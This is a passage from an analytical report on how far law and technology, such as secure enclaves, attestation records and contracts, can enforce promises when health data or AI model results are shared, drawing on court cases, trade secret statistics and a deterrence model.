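UK Biobank has since commissioned something closer to a full survey. In August 2026, it chose the accounting firm KPMG and the standards body BSI, at £1.25 million each before tax, to collect evidence of deletion from about 1,000 institutions (D3 Tenders' *Data deletion Inspections* (2026)). That comes to about £2,500 per institution, which may be more than many data owners could spend on checking a promise.

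The committee says that the agreement allows UK Biobank to audit deletion. Under the 2022 wording, an institution could refuse an audit by arguing that late confirmation of deletion is not a serious incident, but few institutions that want their access back are likely to do so.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that oversight should continue after researchers get access. The inspections are a step in that direction, and they should produce a much better figure for missing deletions than the 700 unanswered requests. But, like a deletion certificate, they can't prove that no copy survives. Tongji Hospital reported that it had inspected every storage device the temporary employee had used and found no other UK Biobank data, but the charity had no independent way to check.

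## What can an injured party recover in court?

UK Biobank does not seem to have sued anyone over the April listings, and a lawsuit would have been hard to win. A data owner that sues has to prove that someone broke a promise, show who did it and put a price on the loss. It must then get past any liability cap, win a court order and collect what it is owed.

Suppose the AI developer discovers that a competitor has its model's answers from the confidential test. The agreement let the evaluator read the answers but not pass them on, so the developer sues the evaluator.

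### What attestation records and access logs can prove

The developer has unusually good evidence of what happened inside the enclave. The signed attestation report would make it hard for the evaluator to deny which program ran. An access log can record when the answers left and which account received them. But neither record covers the alleged breach, which happened later on the evaluator's own computers.

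| Step | What the records can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a breach | Which program ran, and when the answers left the enclave | What the evaluator did with the answers afterwards |
| Identify the culprit | Which account received the answers | Who was using the account, and whether the leak came from the developer's own copy |
| Prove the loss | How much data left | What the data were worth, and whether the competitor used them |
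| Get past the cap | Whether someone ran a program that nobody had approved, which may suggest intent | Whether someone who followed the approved procedure meant to leak the answers |
| Win an order | That the developer took care to keep the answers secret | Where the copies are now |
| Collect | Nothing useful | Whether the evaluator can pay |

The records are much stronger evidence if the breach happened inside the enclave. If the evaluator had uploaded a scoring program that secretly copied the weights into its output, the attestation report would tie that exact program to the test, and an expert could read the code in court. The developer would need to have saved the report, the certificates and the source code at the time, because the rented machine may be running something else the next day.

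A defendant can use the same records. A cloud company accused of theft could produce a valid attestation report as evidence that its staff could not read the data. The developer could reply that physical tampering can defeat attestation, but it would have to offer evidence of tampering.

The defendant holds most of the remaining evidence, such as emails and download histories. American courts can order a defendant to produce it, a process called discovery, but a judge may pause discovery until the complaint describes a valid claim. A judge in the Northern District of California did so in *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (2024), a suit over flawed processors. The developer therefore needs some sign of misuse before it can search for proof.

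### Why a patient's claim against Google failed

Matt Dinerstein stayed twice at the University of Chicago's hospital in June 2015. The university later agreed to give Google the records of its adult patients from 2010 to mid-2016 to train software to predict patients' medical needs. The university removed direct identifiers but left in the dates of treatment. A data use agreement limited Google to listed research tasks and forbade it to identify anyone.

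Dinerstein sued the university and Google. He said the hospital had promised to protect his privacy. He also said Google could identify him by matching the treatment dates with location data from his phone, but he did not say it had done so.

The trial judge dismissed Dinerstein's case against Google in 2020. She rejected the contract claims because he had not shown the economic loss that Illinois law requires. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit went further in *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), holding that he could not bring the case in federal court at all. The US Constitution allows federal courts to hear a claim only from someone with a real injury that has already happened or is about to happen.

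Dinerstein offered several injuries, and the court rejected each one:

- **The disclosure itself.** The court doubted that sharing anonymised records injures anyone, and he had not plausibly shown that the university had anonymised them badly.
- **The risk that Google would identify him later.** A claimant can get damages only for harm that has happened. The court could have granted an injunction against a harm that was about to happen, but it thought this one too speculative, partly because Google had promised not to identify anyone.
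- **Money.** He had not paid the hospital a separate fee for confidentiality. The university had gained a free licence to use the resulting software, but its gain was not his loss. The trial judge had also found that the law gave him no property interest in his health data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Update from Litland Dinerstein Decision* (2020).
- **The broken promise.** The court held that a breach of contract that causes no actual harm is a legal wrong but not an injury.

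The court counted Google's promise against the patient, which is awkward because patients have almost no way to learn whether Google is keeping it. The court also doubted the risk because nothing suggested Google wanted the records in order to identify patients. It contrasted this with hackers who steal credit card numbers, whose purpose is obvious.

Dinerstein was not a party to the data use agreement, but the ruling could also affect companies that sign such agreements. Colorado Lawyer's *Is Modern Standing Doctrine Just Calvinball?* (2024) objects that under it a business could no longer sue in federal court over a broken contract until it had lost money. This slightly overstates the ruling, which also recognises some non-financial harms. But if the evaluator stored the model's answers on a forbidden computer and nobody saw them, the developer might well have no federal case.

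Another federal appeal court, the Fifth Circuit, held in 2022 that a breach of contract is enough by itself. State courts and arbitrators are not bound by the constitutional limit on federal courts, so the developer may be able to take its claim to one of them. It would still have to prove a loss to recover more than a token sum. The two participants could also agree in advance on a reasonable sum for each breach, so the developer would not have to prove what a leaked answer was worth.

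### Epic's suit over a medical record network

Dinerstein could not point to any actual misuse of his records, but the plaintiffs in a more recent case allege that misuse occurred. In January 2026, a technology provider and three health systems joined Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use to keep patient records, in suing Health Gorilla. Health Gorilla connects companies to national networks through which hospitals share records for treatment, and is supposed to vet those companies. The plaintiffs accuse it of letting customers take nearly 300,000 patients' records by pretending to treat the patients. Some customers allegedly marketed the records to lawyers looking for clients, according to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*. Health Gorilla denies the allegations.

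Anyone who requests records on the network states a purpose, but the hospital that answers can't see whether the purpose is genuine. The plaintiffs therefore rely on indirect signs. They say that one customer, RavillaMed, obtained more than 17,000 records in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October but sent far fewer back, whereas a clinic treating patients would normally produce records of its own. RavillaMed calls the allegations baseless.

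Another customer, GuardDog Telehealth, supplied better evidence. In a settlement filed in March 2026, it admitted that it had never provided the care it had planned and had passed records to law firms for as long as it had existed. Days later, one of its owners said in a joint statement with Health Gorilla that its services had been for treatment. Keeler, who has followed the case closely on a blog about health data, thinks the plaintiffs could use the admissions as evidence against the other defendants, although the admissions don't bind those defendants (Keeler, 2026, *Epic v. Health Gorilla*). Health Gorilla can cite the later statement in response.

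It has also been hard to establish who took some of the records. The plaintiffs accused the company SelfRx of retrieving more than 100,000 of them, then dropped the claim in June. Olsen (2026) reports in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* that SelfRx now says it doesn't know who took them. Similarly, UK Biobank's codes led to a hospital project but not to the person using the account.

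Health Gorilla asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, and its arguments show how many ways a defendant can attack a claim of this kind. It says that the plaintiffs have no contract rights they can enforce against it, that they have not identified any false statement it made, and that at most it should have known about the fraud. It also says that their only losses are the costs of an investigation they chose to carry out. That last argument looks weaker against the claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which counts the cost of responding to an offence as a loss.

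Health Gorilla's main procedural argument is that the plaintiffs went to court too early. The network's rules require members to use its dispute process first, unless they face irreparable harm and seek an immediate injunction. Keeler thought in February that this argument could be enough to send the dispute back to the networks. The GuardDog settlement may have helped the plaintiffs, because it describes the injunction in terms that fit the exception.

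The plaintiffs won a permanent injunction against GuardDog but no money. The settlement bars GuardDog from the networks, forbids it to use the records and gives it a week to delete them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026). None of those terms would retrieve the copies that law firms already had, which GuardDog and its predecessor had been supplying since 2022. The case was still pending after the plaintiffs dropped their claim against SelfRx, according to *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, a case summary from the Sequoia Project, a non-profit that promotes health data exchange.

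### Damages, injunctions and prosecution

The developer in the example could use several remedies at once. They differ in whom they reach and what they require.

| Remedy | Whom it reaches | What it requires | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract damages | Someone who signed the contract | Proof of a breach and of the loss | Money to cover the loss, up to any cap |
| Trade secret claim | Anyone who stole the secret, or who used it knowing that someone else had | Proof that the information was valuable because it was secret, and that the owner protected it | Compensation, and sometimes extra damages meant to punish |
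| Injunction | The people named in the order and those who knowingly help them | Evidence of a serious threat that money could not put right | An order to stop using the secret or return it |
| Criminal prosecution | Anyone within the prosecutor's reach | A prosecutor willing to act, and proof beyond reasonable doubt | Usually little money, though a court may order the offender to repay losses |

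A trade secret claim has two advantages over a contract claim here. First, the developer could sue the competitor, which never signed the agreement and normally could not rely on its liability cap. Second, the main federal trade secret law lets the developer recover the competitor's profits as well as its own loss, whereas the university's gain did not count in Dinerstein's case. Running the test in an enclave would help show that the developer had protected its secret.

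Trade secret claims can lead to very large awards. Lex Machina (2026), a company that analyses court records, counted more than 1,500 new trade secret cases in American federal courts in 2025, the most on record. Between 2023 and 2025, juries awarded more than $716 million in actual damages and a further $510 million in punitive damages.

A few huge cases account for much of this money. Charles River Associates' *Trade Secret Lit Watch* (2025) found that two cases produced over 60 per cent of the damages awarded in the first half of 2025. The larger award, $223 million to Zest Labs in a dispute with Walmart, included $150 million in punitive damages. All the other successful claimants in those six months shared less than $200 million. Both large awards came from retrials.

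Few claimants get as far as a damages award. According to Lex Machina, about 65 per cent of cases between 2023 and 2025 probably ended in a settlement, usually for an undisclosed amount. Total awards are therefore a poor guide to what a typical claimant recovers. Courts also disagree about how to calculate damages, and Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* suggests that the Supreme Court may have to resolve the disagreement.

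Winning takes a long time too. Cases that reached trial took a median of 1,124 days, or just over three years, and the loser can then appeal. In one Texas case, a court awarded more than $168 million in June 2024, and the appeals court upheld the award 17 months later, according to The Texas Lawbook. A large company can wait that long, but a small evaluator might run out of money first.

#### Why an injunction must come early

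A court can grant an injunction much faster, because a judge can issue a temporary one within days and hold the trial later. Suppose an employee of the evaluator has copied the model's answers to a laptop and is about to join a competitor. A court could order the employee to hand over the laptop and forbid the competitor from using anything on it. If the employee complies, the developer has lost almost nothing, and nobody needs to work out what the answers were worth.

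The same order achieves much less once the answers are on a public website. The court can still punish the employee for keeping a copy, but strangers who have downloaded the answers are not parties to the case, and many will be in other countries. The answers may also stop being a trade secret, since the law protects only information that is not generally known. Steptoe's *Trade Secret Litigation Shows No Signs of Slowing* points out that companies can both create and lose trade secrets instantly.

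An owner can also go to court too early. Dinerstein asked for an injunction before anyone had tried to identify him, and the court called his fear speculative. The developer therefore has to act after the first real evidence of a threat but before the secret spreads. For a file on a laptop, that may be a few hours. UK Biobank learned of its listings only from an anonymous email, and an owner that relies on such tips will often act too late.

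The owner doesn't have to pay for a prosecution, but doesn't control it. A prosecutor may decide that a breach of a research agreement is a private dispute, or may want to keep seized evidence that the owner wants destroyed.

### Does the chip maker pay when its security fails?

If a flaw in the processor exposed the developer's weights, the developer might want to sue the chip maker. Buyers of ordinary processors have tried this several times without success.

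In 2018, researchers revealed two flaws, called Spectre and Meltdown, that could let an attacker steal sensitive data from a computer's memory. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the work but can leave behind traces of the data that an attacker can read. Buyers sued Intel, saying it had known of the defects and kept quiet, and that its repairs slowed their computers.

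The buyers lost in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023). California law requires a seller to disclose a defect only if it is central to what the product does. The judges accepted that security might well matter to buyers, but the flaws were not central because the processors still computed. The trial court had also noted that nobody had exploited the flaws. According to Inside Privacy's *Court Dismisses Class Claims Related to Cyber Vulnerability Embargo*, some claims had survived three earlier attempts to dismiss them, so the buyers spent years in court without reaching a trial.

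*Smith v. Intel* concerned a similar flaw called Downfall, which Intel acknowledged in 2023. These buyers seemed to have a better case because they had bought their computers after 2018, the year they said Intel received specific warnings. They alleged that Intel kept selling vulnerable chips and that the eventual repair slowed some tasks by up to half. The judge called the fraud claims "a close call" but dismissed the suit, leaving the buyers free to try again. The judge also noted that the earlier suits against Intel, AMD and Apple over Spectre and Meltdown had all failed.

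A customer whose data leaked from an enclave could much more easily argue that the flaw was central, because an enclave's whole purpose is to keep data secret, while an ordinary processor with a security flaw still does its main job. If the customer could also show that someone had stolen its data, the chip maker could not dismiss the harm as theoretical. The Ninth Circuit's decision is not binding precedent, so a later court could decide differently.

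The customer would still face serious obstacles. It probably rented the machine from a cloud company rather than buying a chip, so it may have no contract with the chip maker and may not count as a buyer under consumer law. If the attacker tampered with the hardware, the chip maker could point to its published statement that it does not protect against physical attacks. The customer would also have to prove that its data leaked through this flaw, but an attack that reads traces left in a processor may leave nothing in the logs.

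There is a reasonable case for shielding chip makers from some of these claims. Companies often keep a newly found flaw secret while they prepare a fix, because announcing it would help attackers. Inside Privacy notes that businesses might have faced more liability for doing this if the Intel claims had gone forward. As a result, however, the company whose keys and designs support every attestation report risks its sales and reputation much more than it risks paying damages.

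### Collecting from someone in another country

If the loser refuses to pay what a court has ordered, the winner must find property the loser owns and ask a court where the property is located to seize it. When the property is abroad, the winner's chances of collecting depend heavily on whether it holds an arbitration award or a court judgment.

Arbitration awards are usually easier to enforce. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States, China, Brazil and the United Kingdom, must generally enforce awards made in other member countries. A court can refuse only on limited grounds, such as that the loser never validly agreed to arbitrate, that it had no proper notice of the case, or that enforcement would violate the country's public policy. It may not refuse because it thinks the arbitrator decided the case wrongly. A developer in California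 that won an award against an evaluator in Brazil could therefore ask a Brazilian court to enforce it without arguing the whole case again.

No treaty on court judgments has nearly as many members, so enforcing a judgment abroad often depends on the other country's own law. If UK Biobank won damages in an English court against a Chinese hospital that refused to pay, it would have to ask a Chinese court to recognise the judgment. Chinese law requires a treaty or reciprocity between the two countries, and the hospital could contest whether that requirement is met. Some countries, including Japan, also refuse to enforce punitive damages, which would remove two thirds of an award like the one to Zest Labs.

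Injunctions are harder to enforce abroad than money judgments. Many courts that will enforce a foreign judgment for a fixed sum won't enforce a foreign order to stop doing something, and countries differ on whether an arbitrator's temporary order counts as an award under the Convention. The developer would usually do better to ask for an urgent injunction from a court where the copies are. A data use agreement can allow for this by sending claims for money to arbitration while letting both sides seek urgent orders from any court.

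Arbitration also binds only people who agreed to it. The Convention would help the developer collect from the evaluator, but not from a hacker, a rogue engineer or a stranger selling the data online. To recover from any of them, the developer would need a court with power over that person, and the person would need to own something worth seizing.

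## How much of the protection comes from the technology and how much from the law?

Much of the law's value comes from discouraging misuse, because lawsuits rarely restore what the owner of a leaked secret has lost. Technology also discourages misuse, by making theft harder and more expensive. A simple calculation gives a rough comparison of how much each contributes.

### A test of whether misuse pays

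Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), treats crime as an ordinary choice that people make when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, reasons similarly about computers. Intruders weigh what they could gain against the severity of the punishment multiplied by its probability. Locks only have to deter casual intruders, because the police deal with many of the rest.

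Adapted to a shared secret, the test is that misuse does not pay when:

s × G < c + p × L

The left side is a wrongdoer's expected gain, and the right side is their expected loss from making the attempt. The values in the table are invented to show how the test works.

| Letter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that the attempt succeeds | 0.5 |
| G | Gain if it succeeds | $20 million |
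| c | Cost of trying, such as equipment and bribes | $1 million |
| p | Chance of being caught and held liable | 0.3 |
| L | Loss then imposed, such as damages, lost business or prison | $40 million |

Prison can be included by giving it a monetary value, which Becker calculates by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value they place on their lost freedom.

With these values, a wrongdoer would expect to gain $10 million and pay $13 million, so someone who cares only about money would leave the secret alone. Small changes to the legal terms can reverse that.

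| Situation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does misuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $10 million | $13 million | No |
| A contract caps L at $2 million | $10 million | $1.6 million | Yes |
| L is only the owner's loss of $20 million | $10 million | $7 million | Yes |
| There is no court or other penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Yes |
| There is no penalty, but trying costs more than $10 million | $10 million | More than $10 million | No |
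| There is no penalty, but s is below 0.05 | Less than $1 million | $1 million | No |

The $2 million cap is far too low. Even if the wrongdoer were certain to be caught, the expected cost would rise only to $3 million, so better logs and more audits could not make up for it.

The third row is more surprising, because the owner faces no cap and recovers its whole loss whenever it wins. But the wrongdoer pays only three times in ten. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of law enforcement, gives the standard remedy, which is to set the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. Here that would be about $67 million. Anything above $30 million would make misuse unprofitable in this example, since the attempt is also costly and may fail. Either figure is more than contract damages would normally provide, so the rest has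 to come from punitive damages, prison or lost business.

The required penalty rises quickly as detection gets worse. L would have to exceed $90 million if the chance of being held liable were 0.1, and $900 million if it were 0.01. UK Biobank found the three listings only because of an anonymous email, so 0.3 may well be too high.

Holding innocent people liable also weakens deterrence, as Polinsky and Shavell explain, because it narrows the difference in expected cost between behaving well and behaving badly. Suppose any recipient has a 40 per cent chance of being investigated after a leak, and investigators hold liable three quarters of the guilty recipients they investigate and one in five of the innocent ones. A guilty recipient's chance of paying is still 0.3, as in the example, but misuse now raises that chance by only 0.22. The expected cost of misuse falls to $9.8 million, and misuse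 becomes profitable. Records that clear innocent recipients are therefore fairer and also strengthen deterrence.

In the test, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment, but Becker shows that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. People who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of punishment, and the studies he cites of seven serious crimes in the United States suggest that offenders usually respond this way. This favours spending on detection over threatening larger penalties, though evidence about burglars in the 1960s may not apply well to cloud companies.

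### Why the two shares do not add up

The protection can't be divided into percentages, such as 60 per cent from technology and 40 from law, and the example shows why. Suppose that without an enclave an attempt would succeed nine times in ten and cost almost nothing, and that without the enclave's records the chance of being held liable would be 0.1 instead of 0.3.

| Protection in place | Expected gain | Expected cost | Wrongdoer's expected profit |
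|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $18 million | $0 | $18 million |
| Law only | $18 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| Technology only | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| Both | $10 million | $13 million | A loss of $3 million |

Law alone cuts the profit from misuse by $4 million, and technology alone cuts it by $9 million. Together they cut it by $21 million, $8 million more than the sum of the two. The extra $8 million comes from the records, which make a penalty three times as likely. It cannot be attributed to either law or technology alone, because the records would deter nobody without a penalty, and the penalty would seldom be imposed if there were no records.

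The cost of trying also depends on both the technology and the law. Part of the $1 million reflects the difficulty of attacking the chip, and part reflects guards and criminal law. Lampson points out that bribing an insider is very often the easiest way into a system, and a technician may accept a much smaller bribe if there is no risk of prison. The "technology only" row therefore probably overstates the protection the technology provides, because an attack would cost less than $1 million without the courts.

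Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one reduces the need for the other, and complements if each makes the other more useful. An enclave can be both a substitute for law and a complement to it. Better hardware can substitute for law by reducing the penalty needed to deter misuse. If it cut the chance that misuse succeeds from 0.5 to 0.2, that penalty would fall from $30 million to $10 million. The enclave's records complement the law by making every penalty more likely to be imposed.

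Adams and colleagues describe a way to make those records more useful. The service that checks attestation can log which programs and people asked for access to the enclave. If an independent company or a public body ran that service, an operator would find it harder to alter the evidence of its own misconduct.

### What happens when one layer is removed

A better way to compare technology and law is to remove one layer at a time and see which routes open up for a secret to escape. Each route needs its own test, because a wrongdoer will choose the most profitable one. The table applies this test to an ordinary commercial clean room that uses an enclave. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and operator misuse again has two rows.

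| Route | Without the enclave and its records | Without contract claims | Without criminal law and guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant misuses results | Little changes, unless the enclave was limiting the results | Most of the deterrent disappears | Employees have less to fear |
| Approved code reveals too much | Nobody can be sure which program ran | Review still catches obvious leaks, but hiding one costs less | Little changes |
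| The operator's staff read data through software | Reading the data becomes easy | Little changes, because the cap was already low | The hardware still makes it difficult |
| Someone tampers with the machine | Tampering becomes unnecessary for staff who can read the memory | Little changes | Tampering becomes much easier |
| Someone steals the chip maker's keys or exploits a flaw | The operator could read the data anyway | Little changes, because there is usually no contract | A thief has less to fear |
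| A government orders disclosure | The operator can easily produce readable data | The operator may no longer have to challenge the order | Little changes, because the government has the law on its side |

The law matters most in the first row. Once the evaluator has the model's answers on its own computer, misusing them is almost certain to succeed and costs almost nothing. With a 0.3 chance of a $40 million penalty, the expected penalty is $12 million, so the law protects answers worth up to that much. The same penalty protects a secret worth up to $26 million inside the enclave, where an attempt costs $1 million and fails half the time.

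If the enclave releases only a score, the evaluator may have nothing worth $12 million to misuse. The technology then reduces the gain from misuse, which is often easier than increasing the penalty.

Technology succeeds most clearly in the third row, because a contract with a low liability cap does little to discourage the operator. The reverse is true of tampering, where guards and criminal law have to protect the enclave itself. If they fail, the protection in the third row fails too, because someone who can defeat the hardware doesn't need to go through the software.

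### A model in which an enclave replaces a non-disclosure agreement

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) work out mathematically how far an enclave could replace a non-disclosure agreement. An inventor wants to sell an idea to an investor. The investor won't pay without seeing it, but after seeing it could use it without paying. A non-disclosure agreement forbids this, but to enforce it the inventor would have to notice the misuse, prove it and pay for a lawsuit.

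In the model, an inventor with no protection reveals nothing. Suppose the idea is worth $10 million with the investor's help but only $4 million without it. The inventor keeps the idea secret and makes $4 million, the investor makes nothing, and the other $6 million is lost.

With an enclave, the sale works as follows:

1. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into the enclave. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget.
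2. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and the two negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same moment.
4. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything.

The model assumes that the agents split the extra $6 million equally. The investor pays $7 million for an idea worth $10 million, so each side is $3 million better off than without a deal. The agents don't have to be perfect, because the budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low.

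#### How valuable a secret the enclave can protect

The providers of the enclaves might steal the idea themselves. The model therefore splits the secret among several providers, so that a fixed number of them would have to collude to read it. If k providers collude to steal a secret worth V, each gets V ÷ k. Let q be the chance that the group is caught and L the penalty for each provider. Theft does not pay when:

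(1 − q) × V ÷ k ≤ q × L

This version of the earlier test assumes that an attempt costs nothing and that thieves keep their gain only if they escape detection. It implies that the arrangement can protect secrets worth up to k × q × L ÷ (1 − q).

Stephenson and colleagues estimate this limit at about $1 billion for five providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They assume that a single breach has a 0.5 per cent chance of being noticed and that conspiracies get much easier to notice as they grow, which gives three colluding providers a 4.4 per cent chance of being caught. They set the penalty at $7.5 billion per provider, assuming that a provider caught stealing would lose its entire confidential computing business.

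They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is very sensitive to them.

| Assumptions | Most valuable secret protected |
|---|---|
| As in the paper | About $1 billion |
| Three providers must collude, but working together does not make them any easier to catch | About $340 million |
| One provider holds the whole secret | About $38 million |
| One provider holds the whole secret and risks only a $60,000 liability cap | About $300 |

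The third row is closest to an ordinary clean room, which runs on one company's machines. The last row uses the payout cap from the earlier AWS customer example. It shows that almost all the protection in this model comes from the business a provider would lose. A provider with no customers, or with customers who could not easily leave, would have much less reason to behave.

If the secret is worth more than the limit, the inventor reveals only a part worth no more than the limit. Both sides still do better than with no disclosure, but they lose some of the possible gain. This assumes that the secret can be divided into parts that are valuable separately. An inventor might be able to show one of several techniques, but half of an AI model's weights would probably be useless for testing the model. A developer whose weights were worth more than the limit might have to choose between risking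 all of them and not taking part.

#### What the model leaves out

The model covers the period before a sale. Once the investor pays, it owns the idea, and the inventor no longer cares how it is used. In the AI test, however, the evaluator receives the answers for a limited purpose, and the developer still cares what happens to them. An enclave can delete everything if a deal fails, but it can't enforce a promise about what happens after a deal succeeds.

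The model also still depends partly on the law. The paper defines the penalty to include legal costs as well as damage to reputation, and someone has to establish that a provider stole the secret before its customers will leave. The detection rate of 0.5 per cent is an assumption, and the attacks most likely to succeed may be the ones that leave no trace. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding evidence of who has custody of the machines.

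### Can technology replace contracts?

Stephenson and colleagues describe enclaves in their introduction as a substitute for agreements that would otherwise need a court. In their conclusion, they more cautiously call the technology a powerful supplement to the law and suggest clearer liability for leaks while enclaves remain imperfect. Miller works at Flashbots, which uses enclaves, so the team has some interest in the stronger claim.

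The stronger claim holds in a narrow set of cases, where the secret stays inside the enclave unless a sale goes through, its value is below the limit, and the providers fear losing business. An inventor in that position may not need a non-disclosure agreement. This could especially help small inventors, who often can't afford to enforce one.

Singh, Cobbe and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *Enclaves in the Clouds*. They conclude from European privacy law that enclaves are one security tool among many, which can help a company meet its legal duties but cannot remove them. Enclaves still cannot remove a cloud company's duties, although Europe's highest court has since allowed an exception for some recipients of coded records.

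Singh and colleagues also argue that much of the benefit goes to the operator, which can cite the enclave in its defence after a leak. That could protect a guilty operator as well as an innocent one. If a valid attestation report reduced the chance of holding a dishonest operator liable from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected cost of misuse in the example would fall from $13 million to $9 million, so misuse would be profitable. An enclave can therefore weaken the law's deterrent if courts give its records too much weight.

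They also worry that enclaves will increase dependence on a few large cloud companies. The NDAI model assumes that a provider caught stealing loses all its business, but customers with nowhere else to go might stay.

Their argument is stronger on legal duties than on deterrence. Privacy law applies whether or not anyone is tempted to steal, so technology can't replace it. But in the example, hardware that kept a thief's chance of success below 0.05 would make theft unprofitable even without a court.

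In *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025) propose using both technology and law to protect data. They assume that a company may cheat but will be deterred if it risks being identified and facing legal consequences. They designed their system, OTRACE, to increase that risk.

Suppose Alice lets a budgeting app collect her records from her bank. Under OTRACE, the bank and the app each report every transfer to a service that works for Alice. If the app hides a transfer, the bank's report exposes it. But only the app can report what it does with the records afterwards, so the service has nothing to compare that report with, and the system relies on the law. If the report turns out to be false, a regulator can use it as evidence of deception.

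Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the system is much weaker if the bank can't be trusted either, because the two companies could then hide a transfer together. Their paper describes work in progress and analyses a design, so it doesn't show how well the system would deter real companies. They cite Facebook as an example of what can happen when a regulator lacks such records. Facebook was already under an FTC order requiring regular outside audits when Cambridge Analytica obtained data from more than 87 million profiles, and the audits missed it.

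This third position fits the evidence best. UK Biobank had a strict contract but no technical check on downloads. The test of Google's model used an enclave, but it could not protect the answers that AVERI's staff read. Strengthening the existing protection would have done little to fix the weakness in either case.

### People the test does not describe

The test assumes a wrongdoer who knows the risks, can pay the penalty and wants money, but many leaks involve someone who doesn't fit that description.

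People respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Polinsky and Shavell note that a higher chance of detection may take time to deter offenders, because they have to notice it first. An owner that adds logging or audits should therefore tell recipients about them, even if it keeps the details secret.

**Careless people** don't weigh up a theft. A researcher who accidentally publishes patient records along with her code gains nothing from it, so the test would wrongly predict that she is no threat. Penalties can still encourage care, and they often work better when they apply to the careless act instead of the leak. Suppose that keeping the model's answers on an unencrypted laptop creates a 5 per cent chance of a $20 million leak, an expected harm of $1 million. If audits always caught the practice, a $1 million penalty for it would discourage it as much as a $20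 million penalty for the leak, and a small evaluator could more easily pay. This is a good reason to negotiate an audit right even if audits rarely uncover theft.

**Parties without enough money** ignore the part of a penalty they can't pay. In Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm treats the liability as $30,000. If the evaluator had only $5 million, the $40 million penalty in the test would deter no more than a $5 million one, and the expected cost of misuse would fall from $13 million to $2.5 million. A liability cap has the same effect on a company that could afford to pay more.

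In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem from that of defendants who never reach court. Better records can help with the second problem by raising the chance of identifying the culprit, but they don't help when the defendant can't pay. Insurance would compensate the victim, but Shavell shows that parties with few assets have little reason to buy it, since they would be paying to cover losses they could otherwise escape. Insurance may also make customers less careful if the insurer can't see how careful they are.

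Prison can deter people who have little to lose financially. Polinsky and Shavell argue that it may be needed to deter employees even if their employer is rich, because the employer can threaten them only with financial penalties. This applies to a cloud engineer who could copy secrets worth far more than she will ever earn.

**People with a cause** may want to publish a secret because they think the public should see it, or to give it to a country they support. Their gain has no obvious dollar value, and someone who plans to announce what they have done has already accepted being caught. Raising L from $40 million to $80 million would probably not deter them, so the owner has to make the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by giving fewer people access or requiring two people to approve every download.

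## Why can courts not enforce these promises between rival states?

A rival state can be harder to deter than any of the wrongdoers considered so far, because it may want a secret for military reasons that no fine could outweigh.

Suppose the United States lets a Chinese government institute test an American AI model in an enclave. A signed agreement allows the institute to read the model's answers and judge its safety, but not to share the answers. American officials later conclude that the institute gave them to a Chinese military laboratory. The officials would first have to find a court, then take much the same steps as the developer that sued the evaluator. China would face the same problems if an American institute had tested a Chinese model.

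| Step | Between two companies | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Find a court | Their contract usually names a court or arbitrator | One state's courts generally can't try another state, and the International Court of Justice needs the consent of both |
| Prove a breach | A judge can order the defendant to produce emails and download records | Nobody can search a foreign military laboratory, and the claimant may have to reveal secrets of its own |
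| Identify the culprit | An access log points to an account | The claimant must also show that the culprit acted for the state |
| Prove the loss | Experts can estimate lost sales | A lost military advantage has no market price |
| Win an order | A judge can fine or jail people who disobey | The International Court's orders are binding, but it can't enforce them itself |
| Collect | The winner can seize bank accounts and equipment | Most state property is immune from seizure |

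### Why national courts usually turn such cases away

If the American government sued China in a US court, China could invoke sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally may not try another state or seize its property. The rule is based on the idea that states are equals, so none may judge another.

Courts once applied state immunity to almost everything a foreign government did. As governments went into shipping and trade, companies couldn't sue them over unpaid bills, and many countries made an exception for commercial activity. The United States put the exception into a statute in 1976, and Britain did in 1978. China kept nearly absolute immunity until January 2024, when a new law with a commercial exception took effect.

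It is unclear whether the exception would cover the AI test. American courts look at the nature of an act and ignore its purpose. A government that buys boots for its army is acting commercially, because any company can buy boots. The United States could argue that companies also test software under contract. China could reply that the complaint is about military intelligence, which is not a commercial activity.

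The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993). An American engineer at a Saudi hospital said police had jailed and tortured him for reporting safety faults. He had an ordinary employment contract, but the court held that his claim concerned police power, which only states have. China's statute would probably make the exception even narrower, because it requires judges to consider an act's purpose as well as its nature.

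The two states could waive immunity in their agreement, as governments often do when they borrow money, but they would then have to agree on a court. China would be unlikely to accept an American judge ruling on whether its army had stolen American secrets, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept a Chinese one. A neutral arbitrator is more plausible. In many countries, agreeing to arbitrate counts as waiving immunity from the case itself, but the winner would still have to collect the award.

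### What the winner could seize

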